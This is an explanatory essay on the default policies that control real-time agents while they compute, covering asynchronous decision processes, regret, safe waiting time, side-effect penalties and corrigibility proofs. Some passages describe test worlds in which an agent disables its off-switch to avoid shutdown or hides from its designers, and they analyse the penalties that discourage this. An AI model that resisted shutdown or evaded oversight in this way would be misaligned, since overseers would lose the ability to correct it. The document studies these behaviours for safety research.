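# Safe default policies for agents that act in real time

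## Agents in a world that does not wait

A default policy is the rule that controls an agent while its main program is choosing the next action. Any agent needs one if its surroundings keep changing during that computation, as they do for robots, vehicles and programs that play video games. The default can be as simple as standing still or continuing the last movement. The choice of default matters because some of what happens during the computation can't be undone.

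In an experiment reported in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm move at a steady speed towards an egg while a person waited to press a stop button. The program controlling the arm had already learned to stop when the button was pressed. The conventional version of the program updated its estimates from the previous moment before sending the stop command, and the experimenters had added 50 milliseconds to that update to stand in for heavier computation. Across 80 attempts with four participants, this version failed to stop in time more than four times as often as a hard-wired stop did. A second version sent the command first and learned afterwards, and it failed about as rarely as the hard-wired stop. Both versions made the same decision, but the conventional one broke more eggs because the arm kept moving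 while the program updated its estimates.

The program was an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, for instance the arm's position and whether the button is down. An action *a* is a command the agent can issue. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward *r* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. A transition rule, $p(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

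In this model, the agent and the world take turns. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, a plain-language account from the Montréal research institute Mila, compares this to an "idealized turn-based game" in which the environment pauses while the agent thinks. Chess without a clock works this way, but an omelette on a hot pan, Mila's example, keeps cooking while the agent thinks.

The assumption that the world waits for the agent is built into software as well as theory. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of program loop. In the synchronous loop, the environment waits for the agent to finish and then applies its action. In the real-time loop, the environment waits for a fixed interval and then applies the agent's action if one is ready, or an empty action, written NULL, if not. With a long enough interval the two loops behave identically,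 so the difference is easy to overlook with a small, fast program.

A slow agent can fail because it doesn't act in time. Schneider and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text that the model produces. One version trained on a game that paused while it reasoned. On a new task, crossing the road and coming back, this version made no logical errors, but when the traffic moved once every 400 tokens, 50.8% of its games ended in what they call failure by inaction, typically a car hitting a frog that was sitting in its lane. When the traffic moved every 50 tokens, all of its games ended this way. Forcing the model to answer within every interval removed these failures, but at 50 tokens, 75.8% of the games then ended in a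 bad move. An agent trained in the moving game, under gradually rising time pressure, did much better than either, but at 50 tokens it still lost 19.0% of its games through inaction. Training the main policy for speed therefore reduces these failures without eliminating them, so the agent still needs a default action for when the main policy has not yet chosen one.

### The asynchronous decision process

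Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, give that something a place in the mathematics. They define an asynchronous Markov decision process as

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{async}} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \beta \rangle .$$

The first four entries are the familiar ones: the states, the agent's actions, the transition rule and the reward function. The fifth, β, is the default policy. Whenever the main policy, the agent's own decision procedure, has no action available, β supplies one. It may draw on a separate set of actions, $\mathcal{A}_\beta$, which the agent itself might not have. Averaging over those actions gives the behaviour of a world left to the default:

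$$p^{\beta}(s'|s) = \sum_{a} \beta(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

If the frog sits still by default, the sum has one term, and $p^\beta$ describes how the traffic moves around it. The expected reward in the meantime, $r^\beta(s)$, is the same kind of average. A default that repeats the last action also fits the formula if the state records that action. Riemer and colleagues note that calling β a policy is only a useful interpretation, since one could equally say that the environment follows its own dynamics whenever no action arrives. The interpretation is useful here because it presents the default as something a designer can choose.

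Three durations determine how much that choice matters. One step of the environment takes $\tau_{\mathcal{M}}$. The main policy takes $\tau_\theta$, its inference time, to compute an action. The time between the agent's actions is $\tau_{\mathcal{I}}$. All three can vary at random, but averages are enough for most purposes.

Suppose the agent observes the state at step *t* and starts computing. Its action takes effect $\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil$ steps later (the brackets mean rounding up), and the default policy β runs for the $\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil - 1$ steps in between. The handover is the moment when control passes from the main policy to the default. An agent that finishes one computation before starting the next has $\tau_{\mathcal{I}} = \tau_\theta$, but several copies of the policy with staggered starts can deliver actions more often.

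An agent acting in real time can lose reward in two ways. It incurs inaction regret when the default acts although a better action was available, and delay regret when its own action is based on an observation that is out of date by the time the action takes effect.

### What usually fills the gap

The most common default is the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Riemer and colleagues use it in their Game Boy and Atari experiments, where it corresponds to a human player not pressing any button.

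Repeating the last action is almost as common. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020), a work on control engineering, assumes that the last control input stays in force if a control task misses its deadline. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, use both defaults in three test games. In Freeway and Snake the player keeps moving in the same direction, while in the cooking game Overcooked it stands idle. When they cut the time per game step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of an agent that plans at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent was reasoning, then hit a wall because the agent's plan was made for its old position.

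Present-day robots often have a more elaborate version of the same default. The neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement commonly produce a "chunk" of many future actions at once, and the robot carries out the rest of the old chunk while the network computes a new one. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) tested this scheme on simulated manipulation tasks. The plain version succeeded about 61% of the time with no delay, but only 10 to 12% of the time with a delay of 20 control steps. Several methods reduce this decline, some by smoothing the transition between chunks. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) points out that with one of these methods, the new chunk still depends on what the robot knew when the computation started, so it doesn't account for changes in the scene during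 inference.

A designer can also let a small, fast policy act immediately while a larger one deliberates. Wen and colleagues built such a pair from two language models, with the fast one reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning. As the test games went from easy to hard, the pair's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while a fast model's score on its own fell from 0.89 to 0.15. Quick reactions alone are evidently not enough for hard games, at least those that punish a lack of foresight.

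These categories are hard to separate in practice. Sending no command meant that the arm above the egg kept moving, while the frog rested. "Doing nothing" describes what the program sends, and what the machine then does depends on its design.

### How often the default is in charge

If the agent acts once every $\tau_{\mathcal{I}}$ seconds and its action covers one environment step, the default controls the remainder. Its share of the steps is

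$$\frac{\tau_{\mathcal{I}} - \tau_{\mathcal{M}}}{\tau_{\mathcal{I}}} .$$

Riemer and colleagues ran the Game Boy at its natural speed of 59.7275 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 17 milliseconds. In their Pokémon experiments, the ordinary sequential agent acted once every 5 frames with a network of 1 million parameters, every 8 frames with 10 million, and every 70 frames with 100 million.

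| Parameters | Frames between actions | Time between actions | Share of frames under β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 0.08 s | 80% |
| 10 million | 8 | 0.13 s | 87.5% |
| 100 million | 70 | 1.17 s | 98.6% |

Even with the smallest of these agents, the default policy controls four out of every five frames. Riemer and colleagues give a delay of 596 frames, or close to ten seconds, for a network of 1 billion parameters. A sequential agent of that size would control roughly one frame in 600.

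The intervals come from networks running on single processor cores, and better hardware shortens them. Agouzoul collects estimates for a well-known family of robot models running at 50 control steps a second. Inference takes less than one step on a data-centre chip beside the robot, two steps on a computer built into it, and 13 steps on a slow cloud service reached over 4G. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how long the default policy runs, because with the same network it can run for almost no time or for a quarter of a second at a time.

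The harm a default can do depends on where it can lead before the agent's next action arrives, not on the share of frames it controls. A default that controls 98.6% of the frames only wastes time in a game that lets the player go slowly, but it can lose a game like Tetris, where the pieces keep falling.

### Recoverable states, traps and safe waiting time

Not every irreversible change is a harm. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of cream in coffee, which can't be unmixed but is what the drinker wanted. Definitions of recoverable states and traps therefore have to start from a specified permanent loss, such as a crushed egg or an injured person. A state is recoverable if some available policy can still avoid that loss, and a trap if none can. A robot arm can be in a trap before it touches the egg, if it is moving too fast to brake in the distance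 that remains. A policy that needs a second to compute its answer is not available when a collision is half a second away.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a small example to show why a trap differs from an ordinary mistake. In state $s_1$, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action *b* leads to state $s_2$, where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Over a million steps, an agent that makes a thousand small errors, each losing one step's reward, loses 0.1% of what it could have earned, while an agent that takes *b* once, at step 1,000, loses 99.9%. In a longer run, the small errors account for a smaller share of the possible reward if they become rarer as the agent learns, but the loss from the trap grows with every step.

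An agent cannot, in general, learn from experience which actions are disastrous, because it may have to cause the disaster to find out. If the effects of *a* and *b* were swapped, an agent with no prior knowledge could not tell beforehand which of the two worlds it was in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the untried action might lead to either. Theorists usually avoid it by assuming that the world resets after each episode, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems don't satisfy such assumptions and would break before the agent had explored very far. That objection seems right for the machines discussed here, and it applies especially to a default policy, which acts when nobody is deliberating about the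 risk.

A useful quantity, then, is how long the default can safely run. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of recoverable states and δ for a small tolerated probability of leaving it. The safe waiting time from state *s* is

$$K_\delta(s) = \max\{\,k : \Pr\nolimits_\beta(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+k} \in \mathcal{R} \mid s_t = s) \ge 1-\delta\,\},$$

the largest number of steps for which β keeps the agent in recoverable states with probability at least 1 − δ. The name and the symbol are new here and do not come from the literature, although control theory has a close relative. *Robust Control Invariance and Communication Scheduling in Lossy Wireless Networked Control Systems* (2020) works with a "safe time interval" for machines on an unreliable network. It derives the interval from the states that a machine can reach in a given number of steps, together with the set of states in which its controller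 can hold it against any disturbance.

In an invented example, a robot arm is 30 millimetres above an egg and descending at 100 millimetres a second, with a control step of 20 milliseconds and a stop command that works at once. The arm drops 2 millimetres a step. If the default is to keep moving, the arm touches the egg at the 15th step, so the safe waiting time is 14 steps. The slow cloud service in Agouzoul's table needs 273 milliseconds, so the default runs for 13 steps and the arm stops 4 millimetres above the egg. Agouzoul also timed a compact robot model on an ordinary graphics card at about 405 milliseconds. With that model, the default would run for 20 steps and the arm would break the egg. If the default is to stop, the safe waiting time has no limit as long as nothing else moves. For the frog in traffic, however, stopping causes the collision.

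A handover is safe when the wait, $\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil - 1$ steps, does not exceed $K_\delta(s)$. The tolerance δ must be very small because handovers are frequent. An agent that acts every 70 frames on the Game Boy hands over about 3,070 times an hour. If each handover carried an independent risk of one in 10,000 of ending in a trap, the agent would have a 74% chance of getting through the first hour and less than a 5% chance of getting through ten.

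### If the default can be improved

A designer can meet the condition by shortening the wait or by lengthening the safe waiting time. Riemer and colleagues shorten the wait. Their default policy β is fixed and, in the worst case they analyse, always a poor choice, so it makes sense to use it as little as possible. In an appendix they raise the alternative of refining β until relying on it is "guaranteed to be safe and not lead to irrevertible consequences". They do not build such a policy, but they suggest treating β as a second, faster model and training it. They caution that it should not steer the agent out of distribution, meaning beyond the situations and actions that the training data cover, where there is little evidence about how a learned policy will behave.

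Researchers disagree about how to improve the default, and the literature supports at least five approaches. The first is to have the default do nothing, because a machine at rest starts no new harm. The second, used by Riemer and colleagues, is to keep the agent acting at nearly every step so that the default rarely runs. The third, from control engineering, is a backup controller, a simple default policy that has been proved or tested to reach a safe state from a known set of states. Work on learning from recorded data suggests a fourth, which is to train the default with pessimism, valuing each option at the low end of what the evidence allows. The fifth is to hand control to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that acts or advises when the agent is unsure. Kosoy's algorithm does this whenever it cannot establish that an action is safe.

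Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: in which environments the effects of waiting can be reversed, and whether a cautious default policy stays in-distribution once it takes control.

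## The case for a default that does nothing

The no-op is the simplest default to specify, because the designer only has to make sure that the program sends no command. It is also easy to audit, because an inspector can confirm from a log that nothing was sent. To check a learned default, the inspector would have to work out what it would do in every situation it might meet. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) claims a similar transparency for an AI with a simple goal and an instruction to change the world as little as possible, since people can understand both.

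With a default that does nothing, people also accept no more than they would by switching the agent off. This holds if a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Such a default matters most when the agent's reward function may be wrong. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken, whereas they would have lost only time if the robot had stood still.

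A default that the designer fixes in advance is also hard to exploit, and no rule is easier to fix in advance than sending nothing. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging AI agents for the risk that each action adds compared with a safe alternative. An operator who could choose the alternative after seeing the charge would pick the one that minimized it, so Chen fixes the alternative beforehand.

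Most of these arguments come from research on side effects, where the no-op is only a baseline for comparison. They may not apply to a default policy, which has to control a machine.

### Inaction as a yardstick

In this research, a side effect is an unwanted change that an agent makes because its reward function doesn't account for that change. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers subtract a general penalty from the reward for changing the world. They then have to choose a baseline to measure the change from.

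Armstrong and Levinstein write the quantity that the AI maximises as

$$U = u - \mu R ,$$

where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They define impact as the difference between a world in which the AI runs and a world in which it never started. To give the second world a definite probability, they imagine a start signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would describe each world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai. *R* is then the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

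The definition assumes that an AI that never started has very little impact, which is reasonable, but an AI with little impact can still allow harm. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI will not aim the laser, because saving the planet would change nearly everything. Armstrong and Levinstein solve this by using two AIs, each of which computes one coordinate, assuming that the other is off and the laser will miss anyway.

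### Three meanings of "doing nothing"

Later tests in small grid worlds showed that the choice of baseline, the point of comparison, affected the agents' behaviour in odd ways.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't affect how quickly it can get there. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline, agents using either of the two main penalties described below took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

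The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

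Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the agent's current state. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off whether or not the agent acts again, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline also removes the reward for undoing harmful effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty takes later consequences into account, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. The paper concludes that no existing baseline prevents harmful undoing while allowing useful undoing.

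### Measuring impact from the no-op

A baseline also needs a measure of distance. The simplest is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$\text{Loss}(x, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\ \text{Reach}(b, y) - \text{Reach}(x, y)\} .$$

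Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state and *N* is the number of states. $\text{Reach}(x, y)$ ranges from 0 (the agent cannot get from *x* to *y*) to 1 (it is already at *y*). In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its way, pushing the box into a corner put more states out of reach than pushing it sideways. Agents with this penalty pushed the box sideways, while agents with the simpler penalty pushed it into the corner.

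Turner and colleagues measure the loss of useful options more broadly. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each auxiliary reward function $R_i$, the value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

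$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big| ,$$

and the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)} .$$

The scale is usually the sum of the no-op's own Q-values, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, which are worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing and 4 and 6 if it breaks a vase. Breaking the vase then carries a penalty of 6. Dividing that by the scale of 16 and multiplying by Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67 takes about 0.25 off the agent's reward. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

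The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, apparently because the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve. But with λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

The weight is generally hard to set in these methods. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the weight μ a million times while the AI stays idle, and then make it dangerous with the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment every ordinary action looks like a large change, so the agent either freezes or has too little restraint. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which set thresholds from observed errors. It derives a guarantee on the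 long-run rate of bad outcomes, but the designer still has to supply the baseline action.

### Looking further ahead

Some effects take several steps to appear. In one of the test worlds, people will shut the agent down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. In this example, the agent has a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with each later step worth 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, while doing nothing once is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, even though the choice is between running indefinitely and being shut down.

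Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing outcomes after a rollout, a simulation in which the agent keeps choosing the no-op. One rollout begins with disabling the switch and the other with doing nothing. By the ninth step, where they compare the two, the agent is running in one and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at a single later time misses whatever happens after it. They average over the whole rollout:

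$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s^{(k)}) ,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after *k* no-ops, $V_x$ is its value for goal *x*, and γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The absolute value in the penalty matters here as well. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, hiding from the designers increases the agent's ability to pursue its goals, so a penalty that counts only losses would not discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested the effect of each design choice:

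| Version of the penalty | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets others' work continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-step comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses | No | Yes | Yes |

All five versions also passed two simpler tests, which involved a crate and a pedestrian. These are strong results for such a simple idea, but the worlds were tiny, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. An agent in a real factory would have to predict what happens when it does nothing, and might get it wrong.

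### An agent already in motion

With the stepwise baseline, the methods above give the no-op a penalty of zero, even if it sends a car off the road. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem themselves. On a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car therefore adds no damage beyond what the crash would cause, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

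Lindner and colleagues generalize the objection. Standing still is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous for any agent that has to control something continuously, such as a car on a motorway. Going back to the inaction baseline does not help if the agent took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving at the start. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison avoids that problem, because without the AI the human would still be driving. But a default policy cannot rely on the human driver, because it has to work while the agent is driving.

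The absolute value makes matters worse. It stops an agent from hiding from its designers, but it also discourages the agent from avoiding a crash. Suppose the car will crash at the next step unless it steers. Doing nothing would put every auxiliary goal out of reach, while steering would preserve them all. Before scaling, the penalty for steering is as large as the penalty for deliberately wrecking the car on a safe, straight road.

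The difficulty remains even with rollouts. The no-op rollout and the one that begins with the coffee spill end in the same crash, so comparing them after the crash shows no difference. Averaging over the whole rollout helps a little, since the steps before the crash still count. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could also write a safe baseline by hand, but Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

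*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues instead that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that nobody has to assume it is safe. If doing nothing has a bad outcome, the agent did not cause that outcome, so it is not one of the agent's side effects. This is a good answer to a question about responsibility, but it doesn't help with the choice of β, because a default policy controls the car, and a crash harms the passengers whether or not it counts as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues are right to insist that a default policy be safe. The research on side effects therefore shows how to measure an action against doing nothing, but it gives little evidence that doing nothing is safe.

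### What recent proofs assume about waiting

Two recent works build a cautious default into formal guarantees, and each makes assumptions about what happens in the meantime.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how to make an AI assistant corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the single-round version, the assistant has a proposed action. It can carry out the action and disable the off-switch, wait for a person to approve the action or shut the assistant down, or turn itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$, with the largest weight on the first. $U_1$ is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves. $U_2$ to $U_5$ cover access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness, in that order.

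The waiting step of the proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval or turns itself off, and replaces those moves with waiting. If the original policy made such moves with probability *P*, the change improves its expected score by at least

$$P\,(2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5),$$

where *B* is the largest size that the usefulness score can have. Nayebi chooses the weights so that the bracket is positive, and the best policy therefore always waits. The argument is valid, but the preference for waiting comes from $U_1$, which rewards waiting whatever the situation.

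The minimum-impact step comes later, when the assistant already waits and tells the truth. Nayebi replaces any message that changes the auxiliary goals' prospects with a truthful message that does not, and shows that the total score rises. The penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation for an assistant that cannot observe everything. Its reference point is a "symbolic inaction", which by definition leaves the state unchanged. This inaction exists only for the calculation, so the assistant cannot choose it.

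Nayebi also assumes that waiting never disables the off-switch. The person answers within the same round, so nothing moves while they decide. In a longer version of the game, the world can change between rounds, but asking for approval still takes no time. Neither the unchanged state nor the instant answer is realistic in a moving car.

Nayebi needs further assumptions to show that the assistant benefits people, because a corrigible assistant can still do harm. In his example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person always approves, so the result is −2. He therefore assumes that the person is vigilant, meaning that they shut the assistant down when that is the better choice, and that the expected value of immediate shutdown is at least zero, a condition called Caution. Vigilance alone would improve the result in the example only to −1. Caution may well fail when the assistant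 is driving a moving car. Nayebi lists robotic control among the areas where extending the impact penalty is ongoing work.

Chen's proposal concerns software agents that send emails, make payments and change databases. It pairs each intended action with a "minimal-authority safe default", the alternative that keeps the same intent but commits the agent to as little as possible outside its own system. The agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, records a paper trade instead of making a real one, and logs a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table. The contract between operator and insurer fixes these pairs in advance.

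The charge for an action *a*, which Chen calls a toll, is

$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0}) ,$$

where $L_a$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes the action, $L_{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default, and ρ converts an uncertain loss into a single figure for risk. Before each action, the system compares a cautious upper estimate of the toll with the agent's remaining budget. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. Chen proves that, if the upper estimates are reliable, the total of the positive tolls on executed actions stays within the initial budget.

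The proof requires the loss under the default to be well defined, but that loss can be large. Suppose that paying an invoice now carries a risk of £500, while leaving it as a draft carries a risk of £100. The toll for paying is the difference, £400. If a deadline is about to pass and leaving the draft carries a risk of £700, the toll is −£200, which the system counts as zero. This is better than the absolute-value penalty because preventing a loss uses none of the agent's budget. But the budget doesn't require the agent to act, and the £700 risk of the unsent payment doesn't appear in the total. Chen says that the guarantee is about accounting for executed actions and is "not a welfare theorem".

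### How long the no-op can last

Chen's defaults nearly meet the requirements of the no-op view, because most drafts can wait for hours. For agents in general, a no-op must stay safe for the longest delay the main policy might cause, not just its average inference time, because the no-op also takes over when the main program is unusually slow or stops responding.

A designer can check whether doing nothing is safe by running a single no-op rollout from each state, whereas research on side effects compares two rollouts to judge an action. The number of steps before the agent leaves the recoverable states is the no-op's safe waiting time. For a car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a bend 60 metres away, that time is less than two seconds, because the car can no longer recover shortly before it reaches the bend. The main policy can lengthen the time by slowing down earlier, so it has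 to allow for moments when it supplies no action. The case for doing nothing is sound if the no-op has a long safe waiting time in every state where the main policy might leave the agent.

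## The case for keeping the agent acting so that the default rarely runs

If designers can't make the default policy safe, they can still make it run rarely. Riemer and colleagues do this by having the agent itself act at every step.

Keeping the agent acting lowers the total risk because it hands over to the default less often. The Game Boy agent with a one-in-10,000 risk at each handover was unlikely to last ten hours at 3,070 handovers an hour. If it handed over once a day, it would have a 96% chance of lasting a year with the same default. This comparison assumes that each handover is no more dangerous when handovers are rare.

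### Three ways to lose reward

Riemer and colleagues measure the cost of a slow agent as regret, the reward it loses compared with an ideal agent that takes the best action at every step of the environment. They prove that real-time regret over τ seconds is a sum of three terms:

$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}}(\tau) = \Delta_{\text{learn}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau) .$$

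Learning regret is the loss an agent incurs by exploring, even if the world waits for it. In the worst case, it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\tau/\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}}}$. The bar marks an average, so $\tau/\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}}$ is the expected number of actions in τ seconds. Known algorithms come close to this bound, so their regret per second falls as they run, to roughly a tenth after a hundred times as long.

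Inaction regret behaves differently:

$$\Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) \in \Theta\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}}} \times \frac{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}} - \bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}}\right) .$$

The symbol Θ means that the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The first fraction is again the number of actions the agent takes. The second is the number of environment steps that β controls between one action and the next, so the product is the total number of steps under the default. To show that the regret can be this large, Riemer and colleagues construct an environment with two states. Both of the agent's actions lead to a state with a reward of 1, and the default's action leads to a state with a reward of 0, so each step under the default loses one unit of reward.

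For a sequential agent, $\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}} = \bar{\tau}_\theta$. Substituting this and dividing by τ gives the worst-case loss per second, up to a constant factor:

$$\frac{\bar{\tau}_\theta - \bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}\,\bar{\tau}_\theta} .$$

The loss per second does not depend on the running time τ, so it does not shrink however much the agent learns. An agent that acts every 70 frames on the Game Boy loses 58.9 of the 59.7 frames' worth of reward available each second. This worst case assumes that the default action is always a bad one. When standing still is the best move, the agent loses no reward by defaulting to it.

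The formula also leaves out irreversible harm. In the two-state environment, the agent returns to the rewarding state with its next action. In Kosoy's example of a trap, one bad step destroys all later reward, including reward on steps where the agent is in control. Riemer and colleagues' upper bound counts regret from inaction only on the steps where the default acts, so it doesn't cover that loss. Traps are another reason to keep a bad default from running, but because of them, low regret by this formula is no evidence of safety.

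### Staggered inference

If a network is too slow to deliver an action every frame, several copies of it can do so together by starting at different times. Suppose each computation takes four frames. Copy A observes the game at frame 0, and its action lands at frame 4. Copies B, C and D observe at frames 1, 2 and 3, and their actions land at frames 5, 6 and 7. Each copy starts again as soon as it finishes, so copy A's next action lands at frame 8. From frame 4 onwards, an action lands in every frame and the default doesn't run. If all four copies had started together, all four actions would have landed at frame 4, and the default would have controlled the next three frames.

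Computation times vary in practice, so the copies would drift out of step. Riemer and colleagues' main algorithm prevents this by recording the longest inference time so far. Each copy repeats the following steps:

1. It observes the state and computes an action.
2. If it finishes before the longest time on record has passed, it waits for the remainder and then sends the action.
3. If it took longer than the record, it sends the action at once and updates the record. Each of the other copies then pauses for a share of the difference that depends on its place in the cycle, which restores equal spacing.

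A second algorithm keeps the average inference time instead, and the copies stop waiting as the average settles. The number of copies needed to act at every step is

$$N^*_{\mathcal{I}} = \left\lceil \frac{\tau_\theta^{\max}}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}} \right\rceil \quad\text{or}\quad N^*_{\mathcal{I}} = \left\lceil \frac{\bar{\tau}_\theta}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}} \right\rceil ,$$

with the maximum time for the main algorithm and the average for the alternative. If inference takes four frames on average but occasionally ten, the main algorithm needs ten copies and the alternative needs four. The cheaper algorithm is less attractive for safety, though. An average of one action per frame allows two actions to land in one frame and none in the next, and the default then runs in the empty frame.

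For a network that always takes 70 frames, the default's share falls slowly as the designer adds copies:

| Copies | Frames between actions | Share of frames under β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 85.7% |
| 35 | 2 | 50% |
| 70 | 1 | 0% |

Riemer and colleagues give an inference time of 596 frames for a network of 1 billion parameters, so an agent would need 596 copies of it. In their measurements, the number of copies needed rose roughly in line with inference time, as the formula predicts. But each copy ran on its own processor core. Copies sharing a single graphics chip would compete for its memory, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

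Their main text contains a slip at this point. It gives the average time between actions, for the main algorithm, as at most $\min(\tau_\theta^{\max}/N_{\mathcal{I}}, \bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}})$, where $N_{\mathcal{I}}$ is the number of copies. With one copy that takes 70 frames, the minimum of 70 and 1 is 1. A single slow copy would then act in every frame, and nobody would need staggering. The formula should have a maximum:

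$$\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}} \le \max\!\left(\frac{\tau_\theta^{\max}}{N_{\mathcal{I}}},\, \bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{M}}\right) .$$

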